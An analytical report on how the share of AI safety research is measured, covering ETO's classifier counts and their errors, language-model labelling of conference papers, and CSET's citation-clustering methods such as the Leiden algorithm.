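The classifier agreed with the staff labels on 85 percent of the validation articles (275 of 324), whereas two people agreed on only 75 percent of the double-labelled articles. The gap doesn't show that the model judges safety research better than people, because the model learned from one team's labels and rules, while the second labels came from other CSET researchers. Two readers who each marked 31 percent of articles as safety at random would agree 57 percent of the time, so 75 percent is a modest improvement on chance. The classifier would probably have scored lower if the second group had labelled the whole validation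 set.

### The counts so far

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years. The table shows ETO's rounded numbers for the earlier two. The totals for 2019–2024 are estimates based on ETO's country figures.

| Years | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety share from these counts | Share with a US author | Share with a Chinese author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 1.2 million | 2.5% | 40% | 12% |
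| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | – | – | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.8 million | 3% | 21% | 12% |

The 2017–2022 safety figures come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the AI total from ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Both reports give the safety share as 2 percent, although dividing the rounded counts gives 2.5 percent.

For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21 percent of all safety articles. The unrounded share lies between 20.5 and 21.5 percent, so the total number of safety articles must be between about 55,000 and 57,700. The German figure, 2,588 articles at 5 percent, lowers the upper limit to 57,500. The same method applied to ETO's country figures for all AI research gives between 1.80 and 1.88 million articles, so safety makes up about 3 percent of AI research. As a rough check on the total for all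 AI research, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI work in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles and roughly 10 percent of AI research, which is consistent with that range.

The 2018–2023 figure is harder to explain. ETO reported about 45,000 safety articles and again put their share at about 2 percent. For the share to round to 2 percent, there would have to be at least 1.8 million AI articles, about 50 percent more than in 2017–2022, even though the two periods have five of their six years in common. At the growth rate ETO had reported for AI research, the total should have been nearer 1.4 million and the safety share about 3 percent. Either ETO's count of AI articles rose sharply for some other reason, or "about 2 percent" was a loose description of a larger share.

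Each of these shares is also an average over six years in which the share was rising. Between 2017 and 2022 the yearly count of safety articles grew by 315 percent while AI research grew by 121 percent, so the safety share nearly doubled. If both grew at a steady rate, the share rose from about 1.7 percent in 2017 to 3.2 percent in 2022. The 2 percent estimate is therefore too low for the end of the period.

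The counts also depend on the model that identifies AI papers. In July 2023 CSET found that the method used to find AI publications affects the research findings. A model that labels more papers as AI would probably lower the safety share.

### Correcting the share for errors

The formula for the measured share given earlier can be turned round to estimate the true share:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

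ETO has not published such a correction, and the accuracy of the results below depends on whether the recall of 79.8 percent holds for the whole corpus.

| False positive rate | True share if the measured share is 2% | True share if the measured share is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Because the measured share is only 2 percent, even a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean that about half of the articles ETO counted were not about safety. ETO says the model sometimes produces false positives but doesn't say how often.

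The country figures help narrow the range. A country's measured share can't be lower than the false positive rate there, because the classifier would select that fraction of articles even if none were about safety. India has the lowest measured share among the large producers of AI research, at 1.2 percent (2,327 of 186,797 articles). If the classifier makes mistakes at about the same rate everywhere, its false positive rate is at most 1.2 percent, and the true share for 2019–2024 would be between roughly 2.2 and 3.8 percent.

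False positives would also make the growth look smaller, as in the invented example earlier. If the false positive rate were 1 percent, the steady-growth estimates for 2017 and 2022 would mean that the true share rose from about 0.9 to 2.8 percent, a threefold rise instead of a doubling. The date rules have the opposite effect, and the published figures don't show which effect is stronger.

Outsiders could measure the classifier's errors. ETO releases its labels for every work in OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and CSET (2026) published an updated version on May 25, 2026. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the safety label is empty for works that the AI model rejected, so anyone can compute a safety share from it. Someone who read 300 randomly chosen articles labeled as safety could estimate the precision to within about 5 percentage points. Measuring recall would take much more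 reading. If the true share is 3 percent and the classifier misses a fifth of safety articles, a random sample of 1,000 articles not labeled as safety would contain only about six safety articles.

### Why the American share fell from 40 to 21 percent

The most striking change across the three sets of figures is that the United States' share of safety research fell by almost half. Part of that fall is real, and part comes from changes in the data.

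The Almanac counts an article for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there, according to ETO's *Documentation*. An article with authors in two countries counts for both. Articles with no known country stay in the total but may not count for any country, so missing information lowers every country's share. Suppose 40 of 100 articles have an American author and the database then loses the affiliations for a quarter of each country's articles. The American share drops to 30 percent, although the number of articles with an American author has not changed.

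ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes to the corpus. ETO rebuilt the affiliation data with its own model, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. Some publication counts fell as a result. ETO also removed Web of Science as a source, and with it about 7 percent of the publications. The corpus now draws on The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. ETO still has no country for 28 percent of the distinct organisations in the corpus.

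The fall from 30 to 21 percent shows the effect of such changes. The 30 percent figure implies about 13,500 American articles in 2018–2023, but ETO lists only 11,829 for 2019–2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, since ETO reports that American safety output was 66 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019. At a steady growth rate, the total would have been about 14,600. The listed total is about 2,800 lower, and a 7 percent loss from dropping Web of Science would explain only about 1,000 of the missing articles. Corrected affiliations presumably account for much of the rest.

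If the United States had 14,600 articles, its share of the estimated total for 2019–2024 would have been about 26 percent, or 24 percent if the total had also kept the 7 percent that ETO removed. On this rough estimate, faster growth in articles from other countries and of unknown origin accounts for 4 to 6 points of the 9-point fall, and revisions to the data account for 3 to 5 points.

The causes of the earlier fall, from 40 to 30 percent, are harder to separate. ETO's log of major changes lists no new affiliation model between November 2023 and October 2025, and ETO does not say which version of the data the 2018–2023 figures used. Those figures imply that the total grew by 15,000 articles while the American count grew by only 1,500. If the only change had been to replace 2017 with 2023, about 15 percent of the 2023 articles would have had an American author, compared with an average of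 40 percent over the previous six years. Such a sudden drop is unlikely. ETO keeps adding data for past years, so it may also have added older articles that were mostly from other countries or had no known country.

At the time, ETO wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans among top-cited articles (the 10 percent of each year's articles with the most citations), and that the difference might not be meaningful. The published figures show a much larger change, with the American share of top-cited articles falling from 58 to 44 percent and the European share rising from 15 to 17. ETO may have been comparing the new data with a revised version of the old figures.

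The general direction is still real, because it also appears within the 2019–2024 data, where ETO treated every year the same way. Among the ten countries with the most safety articles, the United States had the slowest growth in output. Chinese output grew by 365 percent, and the ratio of American to Chinese articles fell to about 36 percent of its 2019 level. Missing affiliations could distort this if ETO's sources cover recent articles from one country better than those from another, but the distortion would have to be very large to reverse the trend.

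In the United States, AI safety articles grew by 66 percent, while AI articles overall grew by 35 percent. Safety articles make up 4.5 percent of AI research in the United States and 1.5 percent in China. These figures leave out some Chinese research because ETO excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. ETO also warns that the corpus doesn't cover all Chinese publications.

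The ranking of countries also depends on the topic. In ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, the Almanac page for research on attacks against AI systems and related subjects, China leads with 8,984 articles in 2019–2024, and the United States has 6,064. American output on this topic fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2024. China has only 6,772 safety articles, so at least 2,200 of its adversarial machine learning articles don't have the safety label, even though ETO's definition of safety covers malicious inputs. The safety classifier may have missed some of them. Others may be about generative adversarial networks, which produce images and other data and often have nothing to do with attacks.

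## Language models as readers of conference abstracts

ETO's classifier learned what counts as safety research from labelled articles and hand-written rules. A researcher can now skip that training by writing the definition into a prompt and having a language model apply it to each title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, applies this method to every paper accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety research, or 4.2 percent, about twice the Almanac's 2 percent.

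### Eight years at three conferences

The team used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to put every paper into exactly one of four classes: AI safety, which the team describes as "frontier & misalignment"; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. For each safety paper, the model also picked one of 17 subdomains and rated on a seven-point scale how central safety was to the paper.

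Given a hypothetical abstract about finding the internal features a chatbot uses when it deceives people, the model would probably mark it as safety, classify it as interpretability (research on the inner workings of models) and give it a high score. It would more likely put an abstract on explaining an image classifier's diagnoses to doctors in the class for reliability and explainability.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
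|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because the team finished before NeurIPS 2026. It includes 999 safety papers, compared with 744 from all three conferences in 2025. The missing conference affects the share of safety papers less than the count, since the team found similar shares at all three.

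The post describes the rise as roughly 25-fold, which is correct but rests on nine papers from 2019. If the model had found five more that year, the rise would be 16-fold. Measured from 2020, it is 12-fold. As with India's share in ETO's data, the lowest measured share limits the false positive rate, here to roughly 0.3 percent if the rate was the same every year. False positives could therefore explain much of the 8.3 percent in 2026 only if their rate rose over time.

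The team also searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to at least one. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The team applied a looser rule to non-corporate organisations, which raised Mila's count relative to the companies'. When any affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder in 10. The team estimates that it missed around 10 percent of affiliations.

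The team notes that conference proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, so it presents the figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. A commenter on *how much of ai labs research is safety* pointed out that companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. The same bias affects any conference with many company papers.

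The post gives no precision or recall against human labels. The team revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by its own criteria, and published the full rubric, the code and the model's reasoning for each paper. The post also reports that language models were poor at judging how relevant a paper is to existential risk, and that people sometimes disagreed about this.

### What a prompt replaces

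CSET used prompts instead of a trained classifier for two newer subjects, the development of language models and the design and fabrication of chips. Aiken and colleagues labelled a small set of papers while writing the prompts and a larger random sample to test them, far fewer in total than training a classifier would have needed. Testing still requires human labels, and the conference study skipped this step.

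A prompt also puts the definition into plain words that readers can dispute. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on language model safety, prints the prompt its team used to screen 3,087 records. The prompt defines safety as the generation, detection, classification, moderation or jailbreaking of harmful content such as toxicity and hate speech, and ends with "If the decision is uncertain, answer Include." Under this definition, a hate-speech classifier counts as safety research, but a paper on whether a model hides its goals probably doesn't. The last instruction raises recall but lowers precision. That was reasonable because four team members checked the papers that passed, but without such a check it would inflate the count.

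Finally, a language model can give a reason for each label, while a logistic regression like ETO's provides only weights and a probability. If a reader disagrees with a label, the reason can help show whether the model misread the abstract or applied a definition the reader rejects. But the reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the label, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the label is right.

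### How well language models label papers

CSET prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize a paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence, then used a second prompt to have it classify the paper from that summary alone.

| Subject | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model development | Two prompts | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and fabrication | Two prompts | 86% | 73% |
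| Cybersecurity | Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 80% | 75% |

The prompts did about as well as the trained classifier or better. The perfect recall was probably measured on few papers, because a random sample would contain little work on language model development. Both subjects also have clearer boundaries than safety does. For example, it is usually clear whether a paper helps to build language models. ETO still uses its trained classifier for AI safety.

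*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on safety papers. One person sorted all 144 papers from six years of proceedings of a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six overlapping categories, using their titles and abstracts. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same from the same instructions and agreed with the person on 92.2 and 90.5 percent of decisions, respectively.

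Those figures look better than they are. Each paper needed six yes-or-no decisions, and the final labels contain 153 yeses out of 864, so an annotator who answered no every time would have been right about 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Both models reached 0.88 on privacy but only 0.53 and 0.51 on "Machine Ethics & Safety", the lowest of the six categories. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low scores to overlap between the categories. For example, a paper on attacks that weaken a model's safety training is about both robustness and safety.

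People have similar trouble. The 75 percent agreement between ETO staff and other CSET researchers gives a kappa of about 0.42, assuming 57 percent agreement by chance. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different papers and definitions, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the category rather than the models, so a better model would not remove it.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate generated text, used a more careful procedure. The team refined its prompts on 26 papers that people had annotated, tested them on a separate set of 125, and reported the model's answers only for questions where its accuracy was above 75 percent. A similar test of the conference study could sample heavily from the class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability, where missed safety papers are most likely to be. This would take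 much less reading than a random sample of all 53,466 papers that the model rejected.

### A second count with almost the same rules

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. The conferences were ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, one other general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025. Each figure is within 0.3 percentage points of the three-conference figure for the same year.

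The two studies are not independent. Silva also used DeepSeek models and a similar set of four classes, and 17 of Silva's 19 safety subdomains match those in the post. Their agreement suggests that the procedure is repeatable, but both counts could contain the same errors.

| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
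| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
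| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both counts, and both include very little work on control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to) or on model organisms (models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it). Adversarial robustness makes up 13 percent of the safety papers at the three conferences and 6 percent in Silva's count. Red teaming makes up 12 percent at the conferences and 19 percent in Silva's count. The two subdomains total 25 percent in both counts, so the studies probably divided papers between them differently.

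The categories are also broad. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a similar project, argued that adversarial robustness should be split, for example into attacks that use a model's internals and attacks that use only its outputs. The same argument applies to a category as large as interpretability.

Silva tested the labels by having a second model, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep as either safety or ethics (kappa 0.89), but that figure does not measure how well they agreed on which of the two a paper belonged to. One author then judged every disagreement and sided with the study's labels in 96 of 131 decisions (73 percent). This check would miss mistakes that both models made.

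The definition also shaped Silva's main finding. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, but under the prompt the model had to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva acknowledges that the result follows partly from this definition and therefore adds measures that don't depend on the classification, such as the vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe that harm in safety terms.

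### Prompt wording and model versions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that annotations by language models led researchers to wrong conclusions in about a third of cases for the best models and half for the smallest. Prompt design accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so careful rephrasing did little to help. The task mattered far more, with risks ranging from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for classifying ideology or framing.

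The prompt's definition probably affects the labels more than its phrasing does. Silva compared the labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which also used a language model to filter papers. The ethics labels matched closely, but the safety class in *Mind the Gap!* was broader because it included robustness and explainability.

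Changing the model partway through is riskier for a time series. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 once the number of papers became clear, so Sonnet read about 70 percent of them. If such a project reads papers in date order, a stricter or looser second model will create a jump in the trend. The conference study reports using a single model for all eight years, which avoids this problem. Anyone who adds NeurIPS 2026 with a newer model should rerun the earlier years. That is easier with open-weight models like Silva's, which researchers can store, than with a model that a company can withdraw.

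These errors matter less in other uses. The website *The Guardrail* uses Gemini 3 Flash to pick out safety papers from arXiv every day, and its developer says openly that the model's judgement is imperfect. A reader can skip an irrelevant paper in a daily list, but in a yearly count it stays in the total.

### More research or more use of the word

Even a perfectly consistent annotator can judge an abstract only by what researchers chose to write. Researchers now have good reasons to mention safety, including reviewers' interest and funding, and *You should go to ML conferences* says that safety concerns are part of the motivation for hundreds of conference papers. If a team studies the same attack on a model in 2021 and 2025 but mentions misuse only in the later abstract, the later paper is more likely to count as safety research. Some of the measured growth in safety research would then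 come from changes in how researchers describe their work.

Silva's procedure gives some idea of how much passing mentions matter. The first stage kept 3,172 papers as safety research, or 4.6 percent of the total. The second stage removed papers that treated safety only as a side note, leaving 2,182, or 3.1 percent. The two models agreed less on this decision (kappa 0.46), though the human reviewer backed the study's model in 29 of 34 disputes. Silva also reports that safety papers became more committed to safety as the field grew. This is weak evidence against the idea that passing mentions drove the growth, because the model judged commitment from the same abstracts that authors might have reworded.

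The growth could also come from a change in the systems researchers study. Silva's definition of safety covers "highly capable systems" and puts explanation and robustness work on narrow models in another class. The post's label for its safety class, "frontier & misalignment", suggests a similar distinction. As researchers moved from image classifiers to large language models, the same kind of work could start to count as safety even if their vocabulary and interest in safety stayed the same. The largest subdomains, interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red teaming, could have grown this way. They make up 73 percent of the 2,328 papers, and researchers worked on versions of all four before chatbots. For instance, a new way to fine-tune a chatbot on people's preferences could count as alignment training even if it mainly makes the chatbot more helpful.

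By contrast, the post says that dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Relabelling explains less of that growth, but the three topics together account for only 142 papers, or 6 percent.

The organisation data are a partial check on whether the growth in safety papers is only relabelling. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full texts did. These linked papers rose from 0.19 to 1.25 percent of all accepted papers. Relabelling alone is unlikely to explain this rise, because programmes like MATS exist to produce safety research, though Google DeepMind and Mila work on much else. Safety papers with no such link rose from 4 to 804. They could come from newcomers to safety research or from people describing their usual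 work differently, and the published figures don't show how many come from each.

The simplest test of whether relabelling explains the rise would be to delete the words "safety", "alignment" and "risk", and any sentence about motivation, from every abstract and run the same prompt again. If the edited abstracts showed nearly the same rise, relabelling could explain little of it. If the rise mostly disappeared, the original count probably reflected the wording.

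A model could also compare each abstract with the rest of its paper. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a prompt for rating how far a machine learning abstract overclaims, given the paper's methods and results. A similar prompt could be used to check whether the experiments measure anything related to safety. If a growing fraction of papers made safety claims in the abstract but measured only accuracy, that would be fairly direct evidence of relabelling.

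The field that authors choose for their own paper would help too. The same study used the subfields that authors had to select when submitting papers between 2020 and 2025, one of which covers societal considerations, including fairness and safety. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a dataset that lists a primary area for each accepted ICML 2026 paper. Authors can relabel their work here too, but the chosen area may affect who reviews the paper, so picking one only for its label may be riskier than adding a sentence to the abstract.

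One could measure the effect of the move to language models by calculating the safety share each year among language model papers alone. If that share stayed flat while the overall share rose, most of the growth would come from the shift in what machine learning researchers study. If it also rose, a larger share of the people working on language models would be working on safety, or at least describing their work that way. The edited abstracts would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

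## How citation clusters are computed

Keyword lists, classifiers and language models all use a paper's own words. Citations are partly independent evidence. A paper on jailbreaks that never mentions safety will usually cite earlier papers on jailbreaks, so an algorithm can group them without using their text. Toner and Acharya relied on this when they started from CSET's map of science.

A research cluster is a group of papers that cite each other unusually often or, in newer maps, resemble each other in wording. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe CSET's early method in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They trace the idea to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who they say suggested identifying research communities by what they communicate, not by listing their members. ETO points out that people who study tree frogs cite earlier work on tree frogs but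 may also favour people in their professional network, so a cluster can reflect a shared language or a circle of colleagues as well as a topic.

### Scoring a division into groups

In a citation network, each paper is a point, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. A clustering algorithm sorts the papers into groups so that many of the links fall inside groups. It also needs a penalty for large groups, because otherwise it would put every paper in one group. The two common scoring formulas set that penalty differently.

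Modularity compares the links inside each group with the number that chance would produce:

modularity = (1 / m) × sum over all groups of [ e − γ × K² / (4m) ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, e is the number inside the group, and γ (gamma) is the resolution parameter. K adds up the links of every paper in the group, so a link between two of its papers counts twice. The term K² / (4m) is roughly the number of links the group would contain if every link in the network were cut in half and the 2m loose ends were rejoined at random. Each of the group's K ends would meet another of the group's ends with probability of about K / (2m), and each link uses two ends, which gives K² / (4m) links. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) gives the formula with 2m in both places, which is equivalent if each link counts twice, once from each end.

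The constant Potts model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) introduced in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, leaves chance out:

score = sum over all groups of [ e − γ × n(n − 1) / 2 ]

A group of n papers has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs. Its score is the number of links inside it minus γ times the number of pairs, so a group is worth keeping only if its density, the fraction of its pairs that are linked, is at least γ.

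Merging two groups gains the links between them and adds one new pair for every combination of a paper from each. It raises the score if

links between the groups > γ × papers in one group × papers in the other

Suppose a network has four papers on adversarial examples and four on interpretability. The papers within each group are all linked to one another, which makes 6 links per group. Each paper also has one link to a paper in the other group, so 4 links run between the groups. There are 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs across the groups, so the two groups should merge if 4 > 16γ, which is true when γ is below 0.25.

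| γ | Score as two groups | Score as one group | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 − 1.2 = 10.8 | 16 − 2.8 = 13.2 | One group |
| 0.25 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 16 − 7 = 9 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 12 − 4.8 = 7.2 | 16 − 11.2 = 4.8 | Two groups |
| 1.20 | 12 − 14.4 = −2.4 | 16 − 33.6 = −17.6 | Eight single papers (score 0) |

Every row uses the same citations, so whether adversarial examples and interpretability form one research area or two depends only on γ, which a person chose.

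In a large network, γ mostly controls the size of the groups. Researchers don't cite more papers just because their field is bigger, so density falls as a group grows. If each paper in a group of n papers has links to 10 others in the group, the density is 10 / (n − 1). With γ at 0.02, breaking up such a group would give a better score once it has more than 501 papers.

### Why the size of the network matters for modularity

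Under modularity, two groups merge if the links between them exceed γ × K₁ × K₂ / (2m), where K₁ and K₂ are the groups' K values. Both groups in the example have a K of 16. If the eight papers are the whole network, m is 16 and the threshold at γ = 1 is 256 / 32 = 8. The groups have only 4 links between them, so they stay apart. In a network of 1,000 links, the threshold falls to 0.128 and they merge. They merge whenever the network has more than 32 links, even if all the extra links join papers on an unrelated subject such as crop disease.

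Modularity has a resolution limit: in a large corpus, it can merge small, distinct topics. Traag and colleagues explain this in their 2011 paper with a ring of tightly linked groups, each joined to the next by a single link. By their formula, with five papers per group and γ at 1, keeping the groups separate gives higher modularity in a ring of 20 groups, but merging neighbours gives higher modularity in a ring of 30. AI safety is a small topic in any map of all science, so it could be hidden this way.

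The constant Potts model avoids the problem because its rule for merging two groups depends only on those groups. If a researcher takes a few clusters from the best possible division and clusters only their papers again with the same γ, the same division is still optimal. Someone still has to choose γ, and the 2011 paper leaves open which levels of detail are meaningful.

### The Leiden algorithm

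No known method can reliably find the best division of a large network in a reasonable time, so programs search for a good one. For years, they usually used the Louvain algorithm, which starts with each paper in its own group and moves papers one at a time to whichever group raises the score most. When no move raises the score, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process on the smaller network.

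Traag and colleagues found that Louvain can return groups whose papers are barely connected or not connected at all. Suppose half of an interpretability group covers image classifiers, the other half covers language models, and only a survey links them. If Louvain moves the survey to another group where it has more links, nothing connects the two halves. Louvain only considers moving one paper at a time, and moving any single paper out of its half would lower the clustering's score, so the group stays as it is. Louvain then collapses the group into one point and can no longer separate the halves. In their tests, up to 25 percent of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16 percent were disconnected.

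Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step between moving and collapsing:

1. **Moving.** The algorithm puts all papers in a queue in random order. It takes the first paper and moves it to another group if that raises the score. Any neighbours outside the new group go back in the queue, because the move may have changed where they fit best.
2. **Refining.** Within each group, the algorithm starts again from single papers and merges them into subgroups, but only where the connections are strong enough. It picks at random among the merges that raise the score, with larger gains more likely. A group that has fallen into two halves ends up as at least two subgroups.
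3. **Collapsing.** Each subgroup becomes a single point, and the algorithm returns to the first step with these points. Subgroups from the same group start together but can now separate.

Leiden guarantees that every group is connected. If it runs until nothing changes, moving a single paper to a different group can't raise the score. After enough repeated runs, each starting from the previous result, moving any set of papers out of a group can't raise it either. Leiden doesn't guarantee the best possible division, but it did better than Louvain in tests. On a network of 317,080 points from the computer science bibliography DBLP, the best modularity was 0.8387 for Leiden and 0.8262 for Louvain.

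The Leiden algorithm improves one clustering step by step, though ETO loosely describes it as generating many random clusterings and choosing the one with the highest modularity. The order of its queue and its choice of merges are partly random, so two runs on the same citations can put the same paper in different clusters.

### CSET's citation-only clusters

Rahkovsky and colleagues started with 108.9 million articles that had at least one citation or reference in their data. They formed the clusters using only the 54.7 million articles that had at least one citation and one reference. About 1.4 billion citation links joined these articles.

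They wanted clusters to average several hundred papers because earlier mapping work had used that size. They ran the Leiden algorithm with 20 starting resolutions between 10⁻²⁰ and 0.09 and chose 0.0001615, which brought the average closest to that size.

Rahkovsky and colleagues say their method maximises modularity, but their published resolution, γ, is too small for the modularity formula. At that value, one cluster containing every paper would score 0.99984, and any division that cut more than 0.016 percent of the links would score less. A division into hundreds of thousands of clusters must cut far more than that. They probably used the Leiden algorithm to maximise the constant Potts model or something similar, which it can do as well as maximising modularity.

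The run produced 224,000 clusters, ranging from two articles to more than 20,000. The team then removed every cluster with fewer than 50 articles, because these were noisy and changed between runs. This removed 43 percent of the clusters and left 126,915. The removed clusters held at most about 4.8 million articles, or 9 percent of the articles that shaped the map, but a young and specialised field could easily be among them.

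Next, in two rounds, the team attached the remaining articles to the clusters they had the most links with. These included articles with only references or only citations, and those from the deleted clusters. The team left out about 4 million articles whose links were too weak to place them. Roughly half of the 104.9 million articles in the final set had no influence on the cluster boundaries.

CSET opened its Map of Science to the public in October 2021. The map had about 100,000 clusters, according to the introduction reproduced in Price (2021), *New Interactive Resource CSET Map of Science*. After an update in December 2023, it had over 85,000 (CSET, 2023). The drop may not reflect any change in science, because the corpus and the clustering had also changed.

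### The hybrid map of December 2025

The citation-only method sometimes grouped articles on very different subjects because one happened to cite another, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. In December 2025, ETO replaced it with a method that also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts.

| | Rahkovsky and colleagues, 2021 | ETO, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Citations | Citations and text similarity |
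| Articles that shape the clusters | At least one citation and one reference | Mostly the same, but only if more than 1,000 days old |
| Unstable links | No rule reported | Removed |
| Minimum cluster size | 50 articles | 50 articles |
| Clusters | 126,915 | About 91,000 |

CSET's *Map of Science*, the code repository for the new map, describes how the two kinds of link combine. Each article's references share a total weight of 1, so a link from an article with 10 references weighs 0.1, and one from a survey with 200 weighs 0.005. This keeps surveys from grouping together all the articles they cite.

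For the text links, a language model turns each article's title and abstract into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), and a search finds the 10 articles with the most similar embeddings. These links connect articles that have no citations, as well as articles by groups that work on the same problem without citing each other.

CSET then rescales the links so that citations and text have equal total weight. For example, if the citation links total 100 and the text links total 300, it multiplies the citation weights by 0.75 and the text weights by 0.25, so that each total becomes 75. Equal weight is a reasonable default, but giving text more weight would presumably favour clusters with a shared vocabulary over clusters of people who read each other's work, and giving citations more weight would do the opposite.

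Before the final clustering, ETO removes citation links between articles that don't consistently cluster together. It runs Leiden five times with different random seeds and, according to ETO, drops a link if the two articles share a cluster in fewer than three runs. The code repository instead keeps a link if the articles share a cluster in at least one run. If two articles have a 30 percent chance of sharing a cluster in each run, the three-run rule keeps their link 16 percent of the time, and the one-run rule keeps it 83 percent of the time.

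Links between neighbouring fields are probably more likely to be removed as unstable. A paper on attacks that fool explanation methods would cite work on both adversarial examples and interpretability, and the algorithm might group it with the first field in some runs and the second in others. Removing its unstable links makes the two fields look more separate than the original citations suggest.

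ETO then runs Leiden again on the remaining articles and dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles. It assigns the articles from those clusters, along with those it had screened out, to the clusters they are most strongly connected to. When CSET reassigns articles from dissolved clusters, it adjusts connection strength for cluster size, presumably to keep the largest clusters from absorbing most of them.

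### Which safety papers shaped the map

The rule on the age of articles matters a great deal for AI safety. ETO screens out an article unless it meets one of these conditions:

- It cites at least 10 other articles and came out more than four years ago.
- It cites at least one article, at least one article cites it, and it came out more than 1,000 days ago.

An article less than 1,000 days old (about two years and nine months) when the clustering is run can't affect the cluster boundaries. ETO dates the last full clustering to summer or fall 2025 in one version of its documentation and to December 2025 in another, so the cut-off lies between September 2022 and March 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022).

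If ETO applied the rule as written, most safety research on large language models did not shape the current map. In the earlier count of papers at three machine learning conferences, 2,113 of the 2,328 safety papers (91 percent) came from the 2024 conferences or later, and nearly all of those must have appeared after the cut-off.

ETO may not have applied the rule this way. The 2021 method had no age limit, and the code repository requires only that an article have a title and at least one citation or reference. The repository also differs from the documentation on unstable links, so one of the two may be out of date. But ETO repeated the rule when it published the cluster dataset in July 2026, and the rule has a plausible purpose, since new articles have few citations and are hard to place consistently.

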